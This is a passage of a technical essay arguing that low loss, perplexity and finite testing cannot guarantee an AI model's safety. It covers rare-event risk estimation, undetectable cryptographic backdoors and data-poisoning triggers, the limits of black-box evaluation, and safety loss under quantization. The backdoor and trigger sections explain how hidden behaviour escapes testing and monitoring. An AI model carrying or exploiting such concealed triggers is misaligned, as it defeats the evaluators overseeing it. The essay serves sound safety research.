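A model that is close enough to a well-behaved source cannot behave very differently from it. Let p be the distribution of responses from an ideal source, such as a careful and honest expert, and let K again be the model's KL divergence from the expert over whole responses. Pinsker's inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states along with two related results, gives

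|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √(K/2)

where A is anything that a response either does or doesn't do, such as containing a lie. If the expert never lies and K is 0.01, the model lies in at most 7.1% of its responses. The inequality needs no list of possible lies and no test for them, which makes it attractive as a safety guarantee.

When the expert never does A, there is a sharper limit. Sorting responses into those that do A and those that don't can only lose information, so it cannot increase the KL divergence. Working out the divergence for these two groups gives

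q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

The mixture reaches this limit. If its well-behaved component matches the expert and all its other responses contain lies, then a model that lies 1% of the time has K = 0.01005. For that K, the formula gives a maximum lying rate of exactly 1%, so K alone cannot guarantee a lower rate.

Both limits become useless for long responses, because K adds up over the tokens. The table assumes a divergence of 0.01 nats per token.

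| Tokens in the response | K | Most lies allowed by Pinsker's inequality | Most lies allowed by the sharper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 70.7% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 2 | 100% | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | No limit | 99.995% |

Pinsker's inequality rules out nothing once K reaches 2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead gives a bound of √(1 − e^(−K)), which is always below 1, but at K = 10 it still allows a difference of 99.998 percentage points.

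Under the sharper limit, guaranteeing that a model lies in no more than 1% of 1,000-token responses requires a divergence of at most 0.00001 nats per token. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. If a token averages four bytes, that is roughly 0.3 nats per token, nearly 30,000 times that maximum.

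No one could confirm that a model met the requirement either, because we don't know the true probabilities. The loss gives only an upper bound on the divergence. At a loss of 0.732 nats per token, that bound is 732 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Chen and colleagues prove that K can grow with length even in a model with a single adjustable number, so the growth is not just a result of crude bounds. When such a model is trained on n examples of H tokens each, K can be at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, K also grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not get worse.

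Coverage helps capability, but it doesn't limit harm. A model can give good responses enough probability and still give harmful ones too much. The KL divergence has the same limitation because it averages ln(p/q) over the expert's responses, so harmful responses affect it only by taking probability away from good ones. Theis and colleagues observe a similar effect in image models, where fitting by KL divergence keeps a model from giving real data extremely low probability but can leave a lot of probability where there is no data.

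The reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own responses, would be infinite if the model ever did something the expert never does. But calculating it requires the probability that the ideal expert would have written each of those responses, and nobody has those probabilities.

In practice, low loss on human text has also gone together with poor control over generated text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared four models' perplexity on human text with the corresponding figure for text they generated. The two should be about equal for an accurate model. For GPT-2 they were 23.7 and 61.2, and for the other three models the figure was 23% to 66% higher for generated text. These models are old, and the problem was at least partly fixable. A correction with one adjustable number lowered the figure for an older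 type of network by around 20 points.

### A wrong answer with almost no loss

The loss on a single answer can be close to zero even when the answer is wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a task in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to copy the string. The model always writes the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, so chance plays no part in whether the copy is correct.

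The proof relies on a property called continuity. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) established this property for a large class of Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A Transformer combines information from different positions in a text by taking weighted averages. In a long text, one position usually has little weight, so changing one token usually changes the result only slightly. More exactly, for any tolerance, however small, there is a positive share δ such that if two prompts have the same length and last token, and differ in no more than a share δ of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities for them differ by no more than the tolerance. The value of δ depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt.

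Suppose the model correctly copies a string, such as a row of zeros, at every length, and always gives the right bit a probability above 50% by some fixed margin. If the string is longer than 1/δ, where δ depends on that margin, changing one bit has too small an effect to alter which bit the model gives the higher probability at any step. The model therefore wrongly writes out the original string when given the changed one to copy.

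The loss on the changed string is an average over one very surprising bit and many unsurprising ones. Suppose the model gives 99.99% to each bit it copies correctly and 0.01% to the changed bit. The loss on the changed bit is then 9.21 nats. The average loss is 0.092 nats per bit over 100 bits and 0.001 over 10,000 bits, which is a perplexity of 1.001. The copy is wrong in both cases. If the model is completely certain of every bit of the original string, the loss on the changed string approaches zero as the string gets longer. The average training signal from the changed string also shrinks, so further training on such strings does little to correct the error.

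Veličković and colleagues tested how two models copied a row of zeros and a row of zeros ending in a single 1. The models were a small Transformer that they had trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings got longer, each model's outputs for the two strings became more alike. The probability of copying the zeros correctly stayed high at most lengths, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, and the losses on the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes miscounted and tried to start a new line or end its turn too early. Its results support the general trend, but for only one pair of strings.

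The theorem requires the numbers that encode a token's position to stay within fixed limits, which holds for rotary encoding, the usual method, but not for some alternatives. The model's probabilities must also have a minimum above zero, since otherwise the one wrong bit could have infinite surprise. Finally, the string must be "long enough", which might mean a hundred tokens or a hundred million for a given commercial model.

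If the model samples its bits instead of always choosing the more probable one, the argument also requires the model to be very confident in each bit. With an error probability of γ per bit, the chance of at least one error in N bits can reach Nγ, so γ must be much smaller than 1/N. A model can avoid the theorem's conclusion by writing out its reasoning, if the number of reasoning steps grows with the length of the input.

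Something like this happens at ordinary lengths. Pasten and colleagues gave several models 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and in a version where one changed token caused a syntax error, and asked whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B gave different answers to the two versions in 21% of cases, and Phi-4 never did. Larger Gemma 3 models did so more often than smaller ones. These models are small by current standards and answered without reasoning first, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. This type of error still matters for safety, because "delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups" also differ by only a token or two in a long file of instructions.

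### Accuracy, confidence and loss

Averaging over a long string explains the copying result, but not the yes-or-no questions on which Veličković and colleagues found that loss can favour the less accurate model, since each answer there is a single token. If a model is right with frequency a and always gives its chosen answer the probability c, its loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

At 80% accuracy and 80% confidence, this gives the loss of 0.500 mentioned earlier. At 88% accuracy and 99% confidence, it gives 0.561, so the less accurate model again has the better perplexity.

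Setting the losses of two models equal and solving for the second model's accuracy gives an equal-perplexity curve. A more confident model has a better perplexity only if its accuracy is above the curve. Starting from 80% accuracy and 80% confidence, the curve passes through these points:

| New confidence | Accuracy needed to match the old loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 84.7% |
| 99% | 89.3% |
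| 99.9% | 92.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

Loss can also improve while accuracy falls, if the model starts out underconfident. A model with 90% accuracy but only 60% confidence has a loss of 0.551. If its confidence rises to 80% and its accuracy falls to 77%, its loss still improves to 0.542. A developer who chose between these training runs by loss would pick the one with more than twice as many errors.

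To see how often this happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, copies with a lower loss tended to give better answers, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and answer quality. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with a lower loss tended to give worse answers. The copy with the best answers on the long strings had one of the highest losses there. It was also among the most confident, so each of its remaining errors added a lot to its loss.

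This result comes from one small network on one artificial task, but it suggests that loss is least reliable as a guide to accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. Safety work is often concerned with those conditions, because developers can train models on familiar situations and worry most about unfamiliar ones.

The 80% model has the lower loss, but whether it is the better choice depends on how people will use it. Someone who sees only the answers is better off with the model that is 88% accurate, while someone who relies on the stated confidence, for instance to decide which answers a doctor should check, has reason to avoid a model that gives 99% confidence and is wrong 12% of the time. If both models were calibrated, the more accurate one would always have the lower loss in this set-up. Post-training can disturb calibration, so it is risky to infer a finished model's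 accuracy from its loss.

### Would it help to score only the important tokens?

If a good average can hide bad behaviour, an obvious remedy is to average over fewer tokens. Researchers who work on long texts have tried this, because ordinary perplexity didn't show how well models used those texts. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA 2, which has a context window of only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. Most words are predictable from the nearby text, so a model can do well on average without using anything from further back.

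Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, argue that the problem is the choice of tokens, not the logarithm. In one of their tests, a model has to find a number in a specified line of a long text, and most of the answer repeats the wording of the question. Perplexity on the number's tokens tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

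Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues find the important tokens by comparing two predictions. A large model predicts each token once from the full text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as important if the full text makes it more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable, and if its probability given the full text is above e^−2 (about 13.5%). The second condition removes tokens that are hard to guess even with the full text. In a collection of government reports, the full text made fewer than 10% of tokens more than e² times as probable.

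Fang and colleagues then compared several models' perplexity on 50 of these reports with their scores on three benchmarks of long-text ability. If perplexity is a useful measure of that ability, models with lower perplexity should score higher, giving a correlation close to −1.

| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | More weight on important tokens | Important tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
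| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.85 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.83 |

This is strong evidence that averaging was the main problem for long texts, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) takes the result to mean that perplexity is useful there again. Models that process speech seem to have a related problem. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that alternatives to perplexity over all tokens agree better with human ratings, and that the best model is much closer to human level when judged by these alternatives.

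But which tokens matter depends on the ability being measured. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested the long-text method, with a shorter window, on different styles of step-by-step reasoning in Gemma 3 4B. The correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning was short, so it contained little distant information for the method to detect.

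Veličković and colleagues accept that averaging explains their copying result, and that scoring fewer tokens might avoid it. They also think the measure itself is at fault, because confidence affects it. They are right about the arithmetic there, since the yes-or-no example has only one scored token per question and so no unimportant tokens to remove.

For harmful behaviour, choosing which tokens to score solves only part of the problem. Suppose the model that gives a harmful response 1% of the time always begins those responses with a different token from its good ones. Scoring only the first token then removes the dilution from length and raises the signal from 0.00001 to 0.01 nats. The signal can't go higher, because a good response loses only 1% of its probability, which limits the signal for the whole response to 0.01 nats too. Choosing tokens also doesn't help detect a fault that appears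 on one input in ten million, unless the test includes that input.

Measuring the probability of the harmful response itself gives a much larger signal. If that probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the surprise at the response falls from 20.7 nats to 4.6. But someone has to know which response to measure, and a model can word the same harmful advice in many ways. If a million equally likely wordings share the 1%, each has a probability of one in a hundred million, and the surprise at any one of them is still 18.4 nats.

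## Can testing find behaviour that is rare or deliberately hidden?

Suppose a developer runs m test prompts and none produces a harmful answer. If the true failure rate is f, this happens with probability (1 − f)^m, which is below 5% when f is above about 3/m. A clean result on 1,000 prompts therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A model that fails once in a million prompts would pass such a test 99.9% of the time.

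Researchers have had some success in learning more from each test when failures arise by accident. Someone who hides a behaviour on purpose can make it much harder to find and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, impossible to find by testing alone.

### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

A model that refuses a prompt ten times out of ten may still have a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. If the harmful answer is one particular sentence, a single run of the model gives the probability of each token in it, and multiplying these gives the elicitation probability. Loss is also calculated from token probabilities, but for ordinary text rather than a harmful answer.

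Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

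where ψ(n) is the score of Q(n) and a is negative. (The paper prints the second formula with the sign of b reversed.) They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. In terms of surprise, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 1.5:

| One prompt in | Surprise at the harmful answer, in nats | Elicitation probability | |
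|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The forecast also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer across all prompts, which can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.005% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

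To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 chemical and biological dangers. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates matter more here because they give false reassurance. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

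However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and models copying themselves elsewhere, where its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average.

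All this assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model. The largest deployment in the main tests had 90,000 prompts, and nobody has checked the line at a billion. The line also describes the extreme end of one population of prompts. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, prompts without the phrase may show no sign of this, and extending a line based on them won't reveal it.

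### Estimating one tiny probability

How often does a model give a harmful answer to one particular prompt? If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. It takes the samples from an altered copy of the model, whose changed internal activations make harmful answers more common. It then counts each harmful answer not as 1 but as

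probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered copy

If 100 of the 500 answers are harmful and their average weight is 1/2,000, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is 0.2 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The accuracy of this technique, called importance sampling, depends on how closely the altered copy's harmful answers resemble the original's. If the original writes a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never writes, the samples will probably miss it.

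*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses rare-event methods to study extreme consumption of computing resources by ten open-weight models and two frontier models. It points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

Both build on work on low-probability estimation, which Wu and Hilton (2024) formalised in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate the probability of an output that is too rare to sample, given a model and an exact description of how its inputs arise. Wu and Hilton studied tiny transformers of one, two and four layers, with random inputs such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They estimated the probability that a chosen token would be the model's top prediction, for tokens where the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.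 They found the true values by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to. One version records the model's final internal activations for 65,536 inputs and splits each activation into two parts. It assumes that the parts vary independently, so it pairs every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial activations. It then calculates what share of these would produce the chosen token.

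Wu and Hilton use a cryptographic hash function to explain why a method that reasons about how a model computes its outputs might be worth pursuing, even though it performed worse. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular 256-bit hash, but the probability that a random input gives it is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2^256. Similarly, the method could, in principle, estimate the probability of a failure that no search would find.

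### Why log loss is a poor judge of these estimates

To compare such methods, researchers have to score their estimates, and log loss would be a bad choice. Suppose the true probability is p and the estimate is q, both very small. The expected log loss then exceeds its minimum by about

p × (q/p − 1 − ln(q/p))

Because of the factor p, rare events have little effect on the penalty. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the penalty for an estimate that is 10,000 times too low is 0.00008 nats. The penalty for estimating 9% when the probability is 10% is seven times as large. An average loss hides rare harm for the same reason.

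Log loss also penalises a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate, although underestimating is the worse error for someone worried about missing a danger. It handles estimates of zero badly, and these are common when a search finds nothing. An estimate of zero gets a perfect score if the event never occurs in the test data, and an infinite loss if it occurs once.

Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It is also infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In a real application nobody has those. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scoring rules that avoids this step:

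penalty = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + s)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q

The small number s keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalised than overestimates. The factor in front keeps the penalty for a given relative error about the same however rare the event is. Every rule in the family gives its best score to the true probability. When s is zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1 gives log loss for small probabilities, apart from the factor in front.

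| Scoring rule | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.40 × p | 6.70 × p |
| New rule with α = 1.5, s close to 0 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, just as nine successive one-in-ten chances make one in a billion. With α = 1.5, this estimator beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. With α = 2, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would have good reason to prefer the ranking with α = 2.

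All of this evidence comes from the same tiny models and single-token events. Even there, checking an estimate takes a lot of computation. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, so the "true" value used for the check has a standard error of 48%.

### Backdoors that no query can reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant digits so that the classifier approves the loan.

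Its backdoor relies on digital signatures. A secret key lets its owner compute a valid signature for any message, and a public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. The company adds this check to the classifier, which treats some digits of each application as a message and others as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it works as before. An applicant has practically no chance of submitting a valid signature by accident.

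Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every procedure for training a classifier, and that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered classifier from the original by querying it. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key's length. Choosing tests cleverly or measuring held-out loss wouldn't help the bank, because the two classifiers agree on every input that anyone without the key could feasibly find. Seeing some doctored applications wouldn't enable the bank to make new ones.

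The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the classifier's code. That person might notice the signature check, though they still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor. For white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate, much narrower result, which covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The company draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, and moving an input in this direction flips the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a lattice problem, one of the hard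 problems used in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A variant for another type of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

Developers of language models train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights would survive that training. Their white-box theorem therefore doesn't show that inspecting a language model's weights can't reveal a backdoor.

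Some defences don't require detection. The bank could average the classifier's answers over many slightly noisy copies of an application, which disrupts a backdoor that depends on small, exact changes. This works only if the noise is larger than the changes, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. The bank could also demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure, but it would still have to check that the random numbers used in training were generated honestly.

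### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can tamper only with training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which a secret rule decides what counts as a trigger and enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the attack succeeds, the model reacts to triggers and not to other inputs, so training has produced a classifier for the secret rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. It also follows that poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

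Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, one multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Half of all lists were triggers under either rule, so guessing gives 50%. These are the ranges across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers:

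| Rule | Attacker's model on its training lists | Attacker's model on new lists | Defender's reconstruction on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| 16 secret weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word frequencies. The attackers' models were 79% to 90% accurate, and the defender's reconstructions were 80% to 88% accurate.

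Poisoned models may still be difficult to catch. Kaneko's defender already has examples of triggers and wants to work out the rule behind them, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. In one experiment, the defender obtained examples by searching the poisoned model for likely triggers. This generally worked for triggers made up of no more than eight separate strings and mostly failed for those made up of ten. The search also used the exact response that the backdoor produced, which an auditor might not know.

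The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers in training. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights in 2024. The result therefore offers much less protection against a malicious insider at the developer than against an outsider who plants text on websites that the developer will later use for training.

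### How many tests are enough?

Testing can also miss a behaviour without cryptography being involved, if the behaviour's trigger is rare in the tests but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

The analysis compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except when a trigger is present. Let f be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, d the share of inputs that contain it in deployment, and L the extra harm on each such input, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator runs m random tests and estimates the average harm in deployment. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is no smaller than

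(d × L ÷ 4) × (1 − f)^m

All m tests miss the trigger with probability (1 − f)^m. When that happens, the evaluator sees the same answers from both models and has to give them the same estimate, although their true harm differs by d × L.

If a trigger appears in a small fraction f of test inputs, the chance that m tests all miss it is about e^(−mf). The tests miss the trigger 90% of the time if mf is 0.1, 37% of the time if it is 1, and 5% of the time if it is 3. If the trigger is in one test input in a thousand, an evaluator needs 1,000 tests on average to meet it once, about 3,000 for a 95% chance of meeting it, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. If the same trigger is in half of all deployment inputs and always causes maximum harm, the expected error after 100 tests is at least 0.11.

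Srivastava's abstract goes further and states that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such models while the product stays small. The proof supports this for random tests. If the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier answers, the lower bound on the error is (f × L ÷ 4) × (1 − mf). This contains f instead of d because the proof picks the triggers at random, so on average they are as rare in deployment as in the tests. For a trigger with a frequency of one in a thousand, the bound is at most 0.00025, while an evaluator who ignored the possibility of a trigger would be off by about 0.001 on average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such testing misses dangers that are common in use.

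Srivastava acknowledges this in the body of the paper and covers common triggers with a cryptographic construction. That construction works only if the evaluator cannot run the function that recognises triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature scheme does not have this restriction, because anyone may have the public key. Their result is therefore the stronger reason to doubt that adaptive testing can find deliberately hidden behaviour.

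The paper also claims an advantage for white-box evaluation with a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activations and reports whether a trigger is active. If the probe recognises 90% of triggers and correctly clears 90% of other inputs, its quality γ is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The number of samples that Srivastava gives as sufficient is

18 ÷ (γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

where r is the error that the evaluator will accept and η is the chance of exceeding it. For this probe, with r and η both at 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000. The trigger's frequency in the tests no longer appears, which looks like a way around the barrier.

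However, only the white-box evaluator receives inputs from the deployment, where the trigger may be common. A black-box evaluator given the same inputs could run the model on them, score the answers and average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava's proof also uses, 738 inputs would be enough for the same precision. The claimed advantage therefore comes from the deployment data, not from the probe.

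The proof also contains an error in the formula that corrects the estimated harm for the probe's mistakes. The formula is supposed to be right on average, but it is not. Suppose 10% of inputs contain a trigger, these always cause harm of 1, and other inputs cause none. With the 90% probe, the formula gives an average harm of 0.56 for triggered inputs instead of 1. A correct version exists, but it divides by the trigger's frequency, so it needs more samples when triggers are rare. The published sample size is therefore unproven. Probes may still be useful in practice, particularly where scoring answers is expensive, but someone has to measure how many triggers a probe recognises, which again requires examples of triggers.

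### Perplexity as an alarm for strange inputs

A company can check inputs as they arrive instead of trying to find every trigger before release. One simple check uses a language model to calculate the perplexity of each prompt and flags those above a threshold. This catches garbled strings of characters, which are very improbable as text. It misses harmful requests in fluent prose, which may have lower perplexity than an innocent question full of typing errors. It also raises false alarms, since a threshold set a little above the perplexity of ordinary news would flag a prompt containing a page of *Finnegans Wake*.

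## When compression or further training makes a model less safe, does its loss show it?

After a model passes its safety tests and before people use it, someone may compress it to run on a phone or a cheaper server, or the developer may train it further. Either change can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does this, and training on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. People who compress models usually check only that the models still predict or write text well, so it matters whether such checks would reveal a loss of safety.

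### Pruning and quantization

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values.

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, applied four pruning methods and three quantization methods to Llama 2, a base model, and Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of it. They compressed the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights, producing 140 models. All of these are weak by current standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

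Judged by perplexity, quantizing a larger model looked better than using a smaller one. The larger Llama 2, rounded to 8 bits, had a perplexity of 4.92 on Wikipedia text, while the smaller one, which needs about as much memory uncompressed, had a perplexity of 5.47. Pruning did more damage. All four pruning methods raised the larger model's perplexity significantly once they had removed 30% of the weights.

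Not all of the harms rose with perplexity. Xu and colleagues gave the larger Llama 2 model prompts designed to provoke hate speech, and a classifier labelled 9.4% of its continuations toxic. Removing the 60% of weights closest to zero raised perplexity but cut this figure to 3.3%, only because the model now wrote broken English, which the classifier labelled non-toxic. Removing half the weights with SparseGPT, a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, also raised perplexity, but measured toxicity rose to 11.7%.

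Models were also tested for stereotyping, with questions such as whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. Here, by contrast, as pruning removed more weights, the models generally answered less accurately and their bias stayed the same or grew. The average also hid large differences between groups. Rounding Llama 2 to 8 bits raised its bias score for age by 9.4 points but lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2.

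Perplexity can reveal a harm if it is calculated separately for different groups. Llama 2 predicted African American English less well than standard English, and compression made both worse without narrowing the gap. With half its weights removed, the model still predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English. A single average over both kinds of text would not have shown the gap.

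### Newer quantized models

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, measured perplexity and safety for several newer models whose weights and internal activations they had both rounded to 4 bits. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and general accuracy is an average over 11 other tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

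| Version | Perplexity | General accuracy | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, uncompressed | 6.14 | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, uncompressed | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 4 bits: OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 4 bits: Wee and colleagues' method | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 4 bits: SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 4 bits: QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0% | 54.8% |
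| Fine-tuned, 4 bits: DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 4 bits: GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 4 bits: plain rounding | 118.39 | 34.9% | 37.5% |

Wee and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that perplexity and safety are "decoupled" under quantization. Ranking the seven 4-bit versions from lowest to highest perplexity gives almost the same order as ranking them from most to least safe, with a correlation of −0.93 between perplexity and safety ranks. Their results for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B give correlations of −0.93 and −0.94.

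Perplexity does not show which of the two uncompressed models is safer. The base model predicts Wikipedia text better than the fine-tuned model, by 0.16 nats per token, but scores 12 points lower on safety. Most quantization methods try only to keep the compressed model's outputs close to the original's. Wee and colleagues' method also pushes the compressed model's probabilities away from the base model's, on the 500 tokens where the base and fine-tuned models disagree most. On Llama 3.1, it scored 2.6 points higher on safety than OSTQuant, but its loss was 0.014 nats higher. On Qwen2, the safety gain was only 0.3 points.

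SafetyBench doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a model can refuse far less often without scoring much lower on quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 versions of six small models. It measured quality by how coherent the answers were and how closely they resembled reference answers, not by perplexity. In nine versions, quality improved or fell by less than 2 points while the refusal rate dropped by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the score was probably a poor measure of quality as well as of safety.

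Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, though only 11 of the versions tested used either method. In 22 versions with gentler formats, at roughly 4 to 8 bits per weight, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points when another model judged the answers. Other studies disagree about how much harm quantization does. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier results on rounding a finished model as inconclusive, while training a model with rounding built in tends to weaken its safety.

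### Why the loss misses changes in refusal

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. The study compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed versions, and directly measured the loss on each original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts.

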